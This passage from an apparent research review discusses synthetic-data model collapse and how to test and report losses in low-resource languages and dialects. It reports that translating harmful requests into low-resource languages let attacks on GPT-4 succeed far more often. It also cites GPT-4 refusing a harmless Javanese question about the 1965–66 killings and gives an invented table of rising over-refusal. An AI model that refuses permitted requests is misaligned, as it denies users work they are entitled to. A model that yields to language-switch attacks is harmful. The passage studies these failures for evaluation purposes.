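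When the images drifted too, applying STAR to the generators worked better than applying it to the classifiers. It preserved more of the balance between groups and labels on all four datasets, but reduced accuracy on ColoredMNIST and CelebA. On ColoredSVHN, the groups were better balanced but the classifiers' fairness scores were worse. Favouring a small group can also add errors to its examples, because they pass through the loop more often.

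STAR did not improve fairness on FairFace. Each of the dataset's 28 combinations of gender, race and age has a quota of about 3.6%. If a generator produces a combination in 0.4% of its images, a 25% budget raises that share to only 0.5%, and if it never produces the combination, STAR has no images of it to select. The original photographs were fairly balanced by race, but the generator produced too few non-white faces. STAR mainly increased the number of young white women. The classifier that assigned race was also unreliable on non-white faces, so some of the quotas were probably filled with faces from the wrong groups.

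Real photographs or digits helped more reliably than quotas did. When Wyllie and colleagues trained classifiers on equal parts real and synthetic data, the classifiers performed much better even without STAR, and adding STAR improved them far less than it did in the fully synthetic chains.

The FairFace result suggests a risk for languages too. A developer can reserve a share of every training batch for Greenlandic, but if people haven't written enough Greenlandic to fill it, the rest will be repeated, mislabelled or generated text.

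### Removing bad text and selecting good text

If generated text does more harm than good, a developer can try to remove it. Kazdan and colleagues found that removing it sometimes improved a model more than doubling the amount of human data did. But removal requires telling generated text from human text, and most detectors work poorly outside English and may also reject dialect writing.

Even a fairly good detector can miss a lot of machine-written text, and filtering leaves the largest share in languages whose collections contain the most to begin with. At the error rates Ozaman measured for familiar generators, the purpose-built Kazakh detector would reduce the machine-written share of a collection from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%. For text from models built specifically for Kazakh, the remaining shares would be 28% and 78%.

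Another approach is to keep only the generated text that is good enough. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2026) concludes that repeated training on generated data need not cause collapse if an outside verifier, such as a person or a better model, checks the data. The verifier adds information that the training loop lacks, as a program does when it marks a model's maths answers.

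A verifier can only protect what it checks, though. Guo and colleagues' quality filter, for example, only partly protected irregular verbs. A verifier that favors the standard form of a language could even speed up the loss of its dialects.

Zaghouani recommends checks designed for dialects. The developer first retrieves authentic examples for the model to work from. A prompt for Tunisian Arabic should specify, for instance, that negation uses *ma…sh*, and should instruct the model to flag uncertainty instead of falling back on standard forms. An expert reviews the result if too few of its dialect forms, for example under 60%, appear in the retrieved examples. Native speakers check everything before release. These precautions are sensible, but Zaghouani did not test them, and they require speakers' time, which may be the scarcest resource.

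Zaghouani suggests recording whether each item is synthetic and, if so, which model wrote it, when, and from what prompt. Recording this at the start takes less work than detecting synthetic text later and makes a detector unnecessary, but the labels are useful only if they stay with the text when others copy it.

### A limit of 20%

Zaghouani also suggests capping the share of synthetic content in large datasets, for example at 20%. The paper gives no experiment, calculation or source for this figure, which seems to be meant only as an illustration. People could easily start treating it as a rule, so it is worth comparing with the other evidence.

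That evidence doesn't show a threshold at 20%. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, perplexity rose only slightly with 10% human data, so a much higher synthetic share looked tolerable by that measure. Kazdan and colleagues got their best results with about 50% generated examples when they had 1,024 human examples, and with no generated examples when they had plenty of human ones. The theory of strong collapse implies that even 0.1% synthetic data can matter in a large enough dataset. Under the theorem by Taori and Hashimoto, bias can grow to at most 1.25 times δ if a fifth of new labels come from models, and to at most twice δ if half do. This limit rises smoothly as the share of model labels grows, without a jump at 20%.

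A cap on the synthetic share of a whole dataset can also leave one dialect with mostly synthetic data. For example, a dataset of a million Arabic sentences, 200,000 of them synthetic, meets a 20% cap. But if all the synthetic sentences are in one dialect that has only 10,000 human sentences, that dialect's data is 95% synthetic. A separate 20% cap for each dialect would prevent this by allowing that dialect only 2,500 synthetic sentences. Whether so strict a limit would help or hurt the dialect is unknown, and probably depends on who or what wrote those sentences.

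### Absent or present in synthetic form

A community with little human text may therefore have to choose between a smaller share of a shared collection and more synthetic text in its own language. Suppose its language has 10 million words in a collection of 10 billion, or 0.1%. If speakers of other languages double the collection with generated text, that share falls to 0.05%. The community can restore its share by generating 10 million words of its own, but then half of its text is synthetic.

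Jarvis and colleagues consider human text best, but they think representing a language, dialect or group with synthetic text is probably better than letting it become even rarer in the training data.

Developers decide how often a model sees each language, so they can give 10 million human words more weight without anyone generating another 10 million. Competing for a larger share of online text matters mainly if developers use text in the proportions in which they find it. A community that publishes a small, clearly labelled human collection could be better served than one that fills the web with generated text to stay visible, provided that developers use the collection, which the community cannot make them do.

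Generated text can also make a language look better represented than it is. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, call this "diversity-washing", a superficial response to valid criticism of who is represented in a dataset. They became concerned about it while using synthetic faces to evaluate a facial recognition system. A generator can produce faces in any proportion of skin tones and ages, but much of the diversity in real faces comes from cultural practices that are meaningful and hard to quantify.

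The same could happen with languages. A company could add a million generated sentences in Greenlandic to its training data and report that it had corrected an imbalance, even though its model had learned nothing more about how Greenlanders write. Critics would then find it harder to argue that the company should pay Greenlandic writers.

Whitney and Norman also worry about consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data, which gives people some power over how others use their photographs and writing. Synthetic data weakens that power because it hides the connection between a person and a dataset. If a company trains a generator on a community's recordings and then trains its product only on the generator's output, the speakers may never find out that the company used their recordings.

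## What must a test contain to detect loss in a small group?

A company that adds generated Greenlandic to its training data must test the model on Greenlandic written by people to find out whether the addition helped. To detect a loss over several model generations, it has to use the same test each time, with questions hard enough that a weaker model would fail them. Many existing tests in small languages are inadequate, often because a machine translated the questions or grades the answers.

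### The reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of human-made test material, gathered before the loop begins, on which researchers score every generation of the model. It should include ordinary writing and conversation as well as questions with right answers, because a model can still answer questions about a subject correctly after it stops reproducing the way a community talks about it.

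The content should come from the community too. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) uses 296 questions drawn from Igbo community sources. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. A linguist checked every line of Igbo, and native speakers reviewed each question. The team changed or removed any question the speakers could not agree on. The questions are in both English and Igbo, and some of the Igbo may be translated, so the set is a better example of how to choose content than of how to word it.

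A date before ChatGPT's release is reasonable evidence that a person wrote an English text. It is weaker evidence for languages such as Tagalog, where machine translation was already common online by 2011. For these languages, researchers need to know who wrote each text, which is easier to establish for printed books or recorded interviews than for web pages.

A reference set also goes out of date as facts change and speakers adopt new words. Replacing old items with items labelled by a recent model would defeat the set's purpose, because classifiers can look almost perfect when scored against their predecessor's labels. A better solution is to add new human-made items and score one model generation on both the old and new items, so that researchers can compare results from before and after the change.

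Test items must stay out of the training data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found that 175 of the 450 logic questions in their Greek test shared a run of 13 words with their training data, which came from the same pool. Removing these questions changed their models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of 30 languages, keeps its items private to prevent such leaks, but this makes it harder for outside speakers to check the items.

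M-GATE includes sentences written by linguists, which the model must classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. Burkert and colleagues chose only languages with an accepted written standard and little disagreement about it, so that the right answers would be clear. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. Such a test can detect a decline in standard Kinyarwanda, but it might count a dialect form as an error. A dialect needs its own reference set, in which its speakers decide what is correct.

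### Translated questions

Translation is the cheapest way to make a test for a small language. But translated text tends to be simpler and more literal than original writing, and closer to the structure of the source language, a style linguists call translationese. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) points out that developers often also train multilingual models on translated text, so a high score on a translated test may only show that a model is good at translationese.

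This happened when Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and tested it on school maths problems. The problems came from an English test. People had translated 250 of them, and a commercial language model had translated about 1,100 others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Problems translated by people | Problems translated by a model |
|---|---|---|
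| Before fine-tuning | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| Fine-tuned on part of the reasoning data | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all the reasoning data | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning data, then also on general data | 87.6 | 90.4 |

In the last row, fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 8 points on the human translations but only 0.3 on the machine translations. The language model that translated the problems had also written the maths solutions in the training data, so the fine-tuned models had learned its style of Greek. A search for copied questions would not have found this, because the questions were new. In a chain of models, each generation could similarly fit machine-made Greek more closely, and its score on a machine-translated test could rise while it got worse at the Greek that people write.

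Translated tests also keep the original's subject matter. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic tests, mentions a question about why Nevada gets so little rain. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) cites research in which scores on localized tests correlated with human judgements at 0.68, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for translated versions.

Some translated tests are still useful. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two tests put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they do so for only half of the pairs. τ was as high as 0.89 for exams with content similar to MMLU, but 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. Ignoring ties,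 a τ of 0.51 means the two tests ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently. The Swedish questions were also the only ones without multiple-choice answers, which may explain part of the difference.

Even the program that marks the answers can be biased towards English. Greek separates thousands with a full stop where English uses a comma, so the program used by Kirouane and Petrocheilos read 17.500 (seventeen thousand five hundred) as 17.5. It wrongly rejected only five of about 1,100 answers, but all five followed the Greek convention.

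### AI judges

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to grade answers that have no single correct wording. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed papers that use AI judges. Of 650 papers that mention the method, only 33 used it for evaluation in multilingual or low-resource settings. According to the survey, AI judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, and most studies rely on a single judge.

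High agreement between judges can be misleading. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three AI judges graded short answers in Kiswahili and English. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.94 to 0.97 in Kiswahili and 0.77 to 0.90 in English. The judges probably don't know Kiswahili better than English. They may make the same mistakes in Kiswahili, or the Kiswahili answers may have been easier to grade.

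*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested an AI judge that marked passages in AI-generated stories for African communities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's agreement with itself across three runs was 0.82 in Hausa and 0.81 in isiXhosa, but its agreement with human annotators was 0.08 and 0.07. These figures probably make the judge look slightly worse than it was, because it had to mark exactly the same words as the annotators, who often disagreed with each other too.

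How well an AI judge performs also depends on what it assesses. Uzor and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with native speakers about the quality of the Igbo but not about whether the answers were true to Igbo culture. Earlier, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even the most consistent judge, GPT-4o, had a kappa of only 0.54 across languages on yes-or-no verdicts.

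Model judges can score too low as well as too high. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers did in ten African languages. A constant error would have little effect on a comparison between generations. If a judge always scores Yoruba 10 points too low, a 5-point fall still appears as a 5-point fall.

A judge is more dangerous if its error changes as the text becomes more machine-like. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had GPT-4o choose between a human-written text and a version machine-translated into another language and back. They used 200 examples in each of 30 languages, presented each pair in both orders, and counted only pairs where GPT-4o chose the same text both times. It chose the machine version far more often in low-resource languages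 than in high-resource ones. If the text in a chain moved towards translationese, such a judge could rate it as improving even though speakers thought it was getting worse.

A test can avoid this problem by not asking the judge about the small language. In M-GATE, a model translates an English text into another language and back, and three AI judges compare the two English texts. The judges need to understand only English, and Burkert and colleagues checked the judges' verdicts against those of professional annotators. But the judges never see the translation into the other language. A model could translate "tends to" into the invented Irish verb *tendeann* and translate that back correctly without losing marks. It could also replace every dialect word with a standard one without penalty.

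Native speakers therefore have to grade at least a sample, and should do so at more than one generation. If their scores differ from the judge's by 3 points at generation 0 and by 12 at generation 5, the judge's scores cannot show the trend.

### Testing with the same list that made the data

A dialect test can also go wrong without an AI judge. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, studied five regional Korean dialects. Developers are allowed to train models on the available recordings but not to share them, so Han asked how far synthetic dialect could replace the recordings.

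The synthetic text came from rules that swapped standard words and endings for "markers", forms typical of a region. Han fine-tuned one copy of a model on real dialect and others on synthetic dialect, then calculated how much of the benefit the synthetic data recovered:

(synthetic − original) / (real − original)

Han used chrF to compare each model's output with human dialect. The original model scored 45.19, the best version trained on synthetic data scored 58.97, and the version trained on real data scored 64.21. Synthetic data therefore raised the score by 13.78 points, about 72% of the 19.02 points gained with real data.

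Two other measures counted markers in the output. One, "dialectness", gave a recovery of 92.3%. The other, which checked whether the markers belonged to the requested region, gave 119.3%, which would mean that imitation dialect was better training material than real dialect. Han found that the rules could produce every marker on the scoring list, so the model earned points for using forms that the rules had put into its training data.

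To confirm this, Han withheld a fifth of the markers from the rules and scored new models only on those. Recovery of dialectness fell from 91.8% to 8.1%, and recovery of the regional measure fell from 101.9% to 25.6%. Scores that did not use the list of markers hardly changed; recovery in understanding dialect, for instance, went from 64.2% to 67.6%. The models had learned few markers beyond those the rules supplied, but they had not become worse at dialect in general.

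Han also rescored the same model outputs using different lists of markers. Measured recovery was −55% when the rules could produce none of the markers on the list and 85% when they could produce all of them. The −55% figure is very uncertain because even real data improved the score only slightly on that list. Han did not ask speakers to judge the output. Each comparison with withheld markers rests on a single training run, but a fall from 92% to 8% is too large to dismiss as noise.

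The experiment covers only one round of training on text generated by rules, but the same mistake would be easy to make in a chain of models. Suppose a developer notices that a dialect is fading, writes prompts or filters that favour 50 of its markers, and then counts those 50 markers. The count will rise even if hundreds of other forms are disappearing. Researchers should keep some markers secret from everyone who generates or filters the training data.

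Test questions made by applying rules have a similar limit. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a model convert exam questions into African American English using 11 grammatical features. Speakers of the dialect rated a sample 8 out of 10 for realism. GPT-4's accuracy on social science questions fell from 85% in the standard version to 71% in the dialect version. This is a good way to test whether a model understands the same question in two dialects, but it can't detect the loss of any feature outside the 11.

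### Easy and hard items

A model may pass an easy test by relying on superficial clues. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) shows this for tests of whether models recognize harmful requests. The paper responds to a study of 23 languages in which models' internal activity distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost as well in low-resource languages as in English, even though the models' refusals of harmful requests fell from 88% to 44%.

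Balani and Panda recorded the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B as it processed English requests, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using this activity. They then applied the probe to machine translations of the requests in nine languages. In the easy version of the test, the harmless requests were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. The hard version used XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

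The score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table also shows chrF for the hard requests after translation back into English as a rough measure of translation quality.

| Language | Resource level | chrF | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | High | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | Middle | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
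| Arabic | Middle | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | Middle | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | Low | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | Low | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | Low | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On average, switching to the hard version lowered the score by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in the middle group and 0.276 in low-resource languages. A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results.

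Bad translation could have caused this, so Balani and Panda compared languages with nearly equal translation scores (chrF). Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but Telugu lost 0.208, while Arabic lost 0.039 and Vietnamese 0.019. Across all nine languages, resource level still predicted the loss after they adjusted for chrF (a partial correlation of 0.70), but not reliably after they also adjusted for the number of tokens per word. With only nine languages, the study can't separate the effect of resource level from that of tokens per word.

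The translation check can also miss serious errors. If a translator confuses two senses of "kill", the meaning of the request changes completely but the chrF score hardly changes. The paper also calls the requests it counts as harmful "safe" in one place, apparently by mistake. The probe measures what a model represents internally at one point in time, not what it refuses or how that changes over generations.

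Every language starts near a perfect score on the easy version, so a model could lose a lot of ability before its score fell. A reference set needs hard items written by speakers of each language, who know which harmless phrases sound dangerous in it.

### Counting markers

Dialect markers are still worth counting, provided the list of markers is independent of the training data. Zaghouani recommends that experts from the community check a list of words, word forms and spellings that distinguish their dialect. Researchers then record how often each occurs in a baseline collection and in every later version. For Arabic, the list might include the Egyptian prefix *bi-*, which marks the present tense, and *barsha*, a North African word for "a lot".

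To summarise the change in one number, Zaghouani suggests the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *P* be the markers' shares in the baseline, *Q* their shares in the later text, and *M* the average of the two. The divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M)

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two texts have no markers in common. The next table gives invented shares for three Tunisian markers.

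| Marker | Baseline (P) | Later generation (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ma…sh* (negation) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.600 |
| *besh* (future) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| *barsha* ("a lot") | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The sum for *P* is −0.132 + 0.038 + 0.136 = 0.042, and the sum for *Q* is 0.156 − 0.034 − 0.066 = 0.055 after rounding. Adding half of each gives a divergence of 0.048, which seems small even though *barsha* has lost three quarters of its share.

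More seriously, the measure misses a decline that affects all three markers equally. If each becomes half as common, their shares stay the same and the divergence is 0. Adding the standard equivalents as a fourth category makes the decline detectable. If the baseline has only dialect forms and standard forms later replace half of them, the divergence is 0.31.

The divergence is also insensitive to the loss of the rarest forms. If a marker with a 1% share disappears and the others keep their proportions, the divergence is only 0.005. With three markers and 100 marker occurrences in each text, chance alone would produce about 0.007 on average. Researchers should therefore publish the count for each marker and list those that disappeared, using the divergence only as a summary.

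Marker counts also depend on subject and genre. Zaghouani suggests statistical models that adjust for this. Giving every model generation the same prompts would remove much of the problem.

### One text is not enough

To detect a loss of variety, a test must compare many generated texts with many human texts, not just one of each. If 5% of Tunisian writers use a certain expression, any single text will probably lack it, whether a person or a model wrote it. But the chance that none of 100 independent human texts contains it is less than 1%. If it is missing from 100 independent generated texts, the model has probably stopped using it, or almost stopped.

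Scoring a model against a single human text can reward it for losing a less common form. If 60% of Gulf Arabic writers use the spelling *chinna* and 40% use *kinna*, a model that uses both in those proportions will match a randomly chosen writer 52% of the time. A model that always writes *chinna* will match 60% of the time, so it scores higher despite having lost *kinna*.

A test should therefore compare many generated texts with many human ones on the same prompts. It should also cover several communities, because testing only one can't show whether the differences between them have shrunk. Han measured how much each model changed a standard Korean sentence when asked for a regional dialect. In human text, the amount of change varied considerably from region to region. The model trained on real dialect reproduced 76% of that variation, and the one trained on synthetic dialect reproduced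 only 31%.

### How many items

Small tests can't detect small losses. If a model gets 70% of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval is

70% ± 1.96 · √(0.7 · 0.3 / 100)

or about 9 points either way. The Estonian part of INCLUDE, one of the exam collections used by Thellmann and colleagues, has 224 questions, which would give about 6 points either way.

To compare two generations, researchers have to decide how small a fall they want to detect. If accuracy falls from *p₁* to *p₂*, the number of items needed at each generation is roughly

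n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% requires about 1,370 items for each group, and detecting a fall from 70% to 60% requires about 350.

The formula assumes different questions at each generation. Reusing a fixed reference set saves a small community a lot of work because it usually requires fewer questions. Researchers can ignore those that a model got right both times or wrong both times, as in McNemar's test, which Uzor and colleagues used to compare answers in English and Igbo. If a model newly fails 10% of the questions and newly passes 5%, accuracy falls by 5 points and about 470 questions are enough to detect the fall. If it newly fails 15% and newly passes 10%, accuracy falls by the same amount, but about 780 questions are needed.

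Adding test questions does not reduce variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same Greek model three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the model's starting values and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the lowest-scoring run, the model failed to answer in the requested format 41% of the time, so part of the difference had little to do with reasoning. If scores generally varied this much, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 5-point fall would take about 12 chains trained on generated text and 12 control chains. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the variation, but a single chain is clearly weak evidence of a small loss.

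Other measurements may vary less between training runs than accuracy does. Across the same three runs, the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. When Han repeated one of the Korean experiments with a new seed, the dialectness score changed by less than 1% and the regional score by about 6%. If marker counts are equally stable elsewhere, researchers could use them to detect a loss with far fewer training runs than accuracy requires.

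## How should results be reported so that an average does not hide the loss?

Even a test with enough good questions can miss a loss if its publisher reports only the average. Imagine a multiple-choice test in 20 languages, where one small language supplies 1% of the questions. Over several generations, the model's score in that language falls from 60% to 30%, while its score in each of the other 19 rises by half a point. The overall average changes by

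0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.195

so the published score goes up by 0.2 points. A gain of just 0.3 points in the other languages would have cancelled out the loss.

### How much ability is left

In that example, the small language seems to have kept half of its score, since 30 is half of 60. But if each question has four options, guessing alone earns 25%. The retention ratio subtracts this first:

(sₜ − c) / (s₀ − c)

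Here s₀ is the group's score at generation 0, sₜ is its score at generation *t*, and *c* is the score expected from guessing. The result is (30 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 14%, so the model has lost most of its ability in that language.

The ratio compares each group with its own starting point, so a gap that existed before the loop began doesn't count as a loss. But the ratio is unreliable when the starting score is close to the score expected from guessing. With 500 different questions at each generation, the 95% interval around the 14% runs from about 3% to 26%. For a language that started at 35% and fell to 30%, the ratio is 50% and the interval runs from about 5% to 95%. Researchers should print the raw scores beside the ratio, and omit the ratio where the generation 0 model scored barely above guessing.

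### What each summary leaves out

Benchmarks can summarise the same results in several ways. To continue the example, suppose English starts at 90%, seventeen other languages at 80% each, the small language at 60% and one very weak language at 28%. English has 30% of the questions and 30% of the speakers. The small language and the very weak one each have 1% of the questions and 0.1% of the speakers. The other seventeen share the rest equally.

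| Summary | Generation 0 | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by questions | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| Average with equal weight for each language | 76.9 | 75.9 |
| Average weighted by speakers | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Lowest-scoring language | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| 10th percentile (the second-lowest of 20) | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 62.0 | 62.0 |

An average weighted by number of questions depends on how much material the test's makers could find in each language. Weighting by number of speakers reflects the experience of a typical user, but a language as small as Greenlandic has almost no effect on the result. Weighting every language equally shows the loss, but only as a 1-point decline in the average, which could also come from a slight decline in every language.

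The lowest score does not show the loss because another language scored even lower both times. The 10th percentile shows it here only because the small language happened to have the second-lowest score. In a test with 42 languages, the 10th percentile is the fifth-lowest score, so the four lowest scores could fall to zero without changing it.

The gap between two languages can also narrow when both get worse. If the score for English fell from 90% to 70% and the score for the small language fell from 60% to 50%, the gap would narrow from 30 points to 20.

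The simplest figure to report alongside the average is the largest fall in any group, with the group's name. In the example, that fall is 30 points, and gains in other groups do not reduce it. The largest fall does not show which languages were already weak at generation 0, so the lowest score is also worth publishing.

The choice of summary can change which model looks safest. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) takes another team's harmlessness scores for four older models in ten languages and reports each model's lowest score alongside its average. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6, but its lowest score was 62.6, in Bengali. PaLM-2 averaged 82.2 and never scored below 70.1. Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

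Missing results can also make a model look better. Llama-2 had no scores for Arabic or Bengali, and its lowest score was 63.5, slightly higher than ChatGPT's 62.6. Without those two languages, ChatGPT's lowest score would be 79.0. Benchmark makers should therefore fix the list of languages in advance and mark any missing scores as missing.

A model's safety in its weakest language matters even to people who don't speak that language, because anyone can translate a harmful request into it. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of GPT-4 in which attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time in English but nearly 80% of the time when attackers could draw on several low-resource languages. Newer models may resist such attacks much better, but the same reasoning applies to them.

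OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a worst-case test in which an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. A benchmark could similarly count a harmful request as refused only if the model refuses it in every language tested.

### A model table

The next table shows how an alignment benchmark could report a chain of models. **All of its figures are invented.** It uses three measures:

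- **Honesty.** The model first answers a yes-or-no question correctly. A user then urges it to say the opposite, and it passes if it keeps to its answer.
- **Harmful requests refused.** Higher is better.
- **Harmless requests refused.** Lower is better. Lucas and colleagues give a real example from 2024, in which GPT-4 refused to discuss Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66 when asked in Javanese, but answered the same question in English.

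The synthetic share is the percentage of each language or dialect's training text that models generated. "Items" is the number of test items for each measure, and the other figures are percentages with 95% intervals.

| Group | Generation | Synthetic share | Honesty | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English (1,000 items) | 0 | 0 | 88 ± 2 | 96 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
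| | 1 | 5 | 88 ± 2 | 96 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| | 3 | 13 | 89 ± 2 | 96 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| | 5 | 20 | 89 ± 2 | 97 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| African American English (500 items) | 0 | 0 | 84 ± 3 | 94 ± 2 | 9 ± 3 |
| | 1 | 9 | 84 ± 3 | 94 ± 2 | 12 ± 3 |
| | 3 | 23 | 82 ± 3 | 95 ± 2 | 19 ± 3 |
| | 5 | 33 | 81 ± 3 | 95 ± 2 | 27 ± 4 |
| Swahili (500 items) | 0 | 0 | 80 ± 4 | 90 ± 3 | 7 ± 2 |
| | 1 | 20 | 80 ± 4 | 89 ± 3 | 7 ± 2 |
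| | 3 | 43 | 79 ± 4 | 87 ± 3 | 8 ± 2 |
| | 5 | 56 | 78 ± 4 | 86 ± 3 | 8 ± 2 |
| Greenlandic (250 items) | 0 | 0 | 70 ± 6 | 78 ± 5 | 14 ± 4 |
| | 1 | 50 | 67 ± 6 | 73 ± 6 | 12 ± 4 |
| | 3 | 75 | 58 ± 6 | 60 ± 6 | 9 ± 4 |
| | 5 | 83 | 47 ± 6 | 44 ± 6 | 6 ± 3 |

In standard English, almost nothing changes over the five generations. Swahili declines slightly on all three measures, but each decline could be due to chance.

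When people write in African American English, the model keeps refusing about 95% of harmful requests, so a test made up only of harmful requests would show no problem. But by generation 5 it also refuses 27% of the harmless requests tested, up from 9%.

The Greenlandic results show the opposite pattern. Judged only by harmless requests, Greenlandic improves the most of any group, because refusals fall from 14% to 6%. But refusals of harmful requests also fall, from 78% to 44%. The model now answers more requests of both kinds in Greenlandic, including ones it should refuse.

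The percentage of harmful requests a model refuses, minus the percentage of harmless ones it refuses, shows how well it tells them apart. This difference would be about zero for a model that refused requests at random, however many it refused, so the score needs no further correction for guessing. Between generations 0 and 5, it falls from 85 to 68 points in African American English and from 64 to 38 in Greenlandic, so the retention ratios are 80% and 59%, compared with 94% for Swahili and 102% for standard English. Reports should still include both refusal percentages, because a ratio of 80% doesn't show whether a model has become too strict or too permissive.

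The Greenlandic honesty score fell from 70% to 47%. A model that chose between "yes" and "no" at random would score 50%, so no measurable honesty is left on this test, and describing the fall as a loss of one third would understate it. Models that have forgotten facts also answer fewer of the opening questions correctly, which leaves fewer usable items, so the researchers would have to start with extra questions.

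When the four groups are weighted equally, the average share of harmless requests refused rises only from 8.5% to 11%, because the fall in Greenlandic partly offsets the sharp rise in African American English.

The table can't show that generated text caused these changes. Greenlandic has the highest synthetic share and the largest loss of honesty, but Swahili, at 56%, changes less than African American English does at 33%. To test the cause, the benchmark would need a matching table for a control chain trained on human text, and results from repeated training runs.

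### What developers publish

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for each group. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs. The highest error rate among the programs was about 35% for darker-skinned women but under 1% for lighter-skinned men. The following year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed publishing each model with a model card, a short document that includes its results for different groups. The system cards that AI companies publish today are much longer, but they often combine the results for different groups.

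For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Across all seven languages combined, the model without a system prompt responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, with a margin of error of 0.73 points. If each language had the same number of requests, this average could mean 94.67% in every language, or 99% in six of them and 69% in the seventh. The margin of error doesn't help tell these cases apart.

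The combined figure for harmless requests is more informative. The model refused 0% of them without a system prompt, and since a refusal rate can't be negative, the rate must have been about zero in all seven languages. But none of the seven is usually considered low-resource, so we can't learn much about small languages from either result.

The card also gives average scores across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, which are 94.0% for Fable 5.1 and 93.6% for Fable 5. The average could rise by those 0.4 points even if one language fell by 30 points, as long as the other 41 gained about 1.1 points each. There is no sign that this happened, but the average can't rule it out.

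For its newer models, Anthropic publishes Global-MMLU scores in 15 languages as percentages of each model's English score. These percentages are useful for comparing languages, but less useful for following one language over time. If a model's English and Yoruba scores both fell by a tenth, Yoruba's percentage would stay the same.

These percentages also don't correct for guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5's Yoruba score is 87.0% of its English score. If its English score were 90%, its Yoruba score would be 78.3%, and subtracting 25 points from each to account for guessing would lower the ratio to 82%. Anthropic also excludes questions that the model didn't answer or that safety filters blocked. These make up as much as 1.7% of the total, which is larger than Fable 5.2's 1.5-point shortfall in Yoruba.

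According to MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, an article in a trade magazine, OpenAI also reported GPT-5's scores by language on a knowledge test professionally translated into 13 languages. The version that reasons before answering did marginally better than an earlier model in Swahili and Yoruba, but slightly worse in French and German. An average over the 13 languages would have hidden this difference.

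The system card for GPT-4o, an older model, listed the number of test items for each language, which ranged from 475 to 523. Readers could therefore work out that the scores had margins of error of roughly 4 points. The GPT-6 Astra card divides its main safety results by type of harm and has separate tests for users under 18. Reporting results separately for each language would follow the same principle.

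A table like the invented one also needs to show the share of training data that is synthetic. Anthropic says the training data for Fable 5.1 includes synthetic data generated by other models, but doesn't give the share in its description of that data. Developers may regard the share as a trade secret, but even a range for each language, such as "under 10%" or "over half", would let outsiders compare losses with how much of the text was generated.

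### How much safety research is only about English

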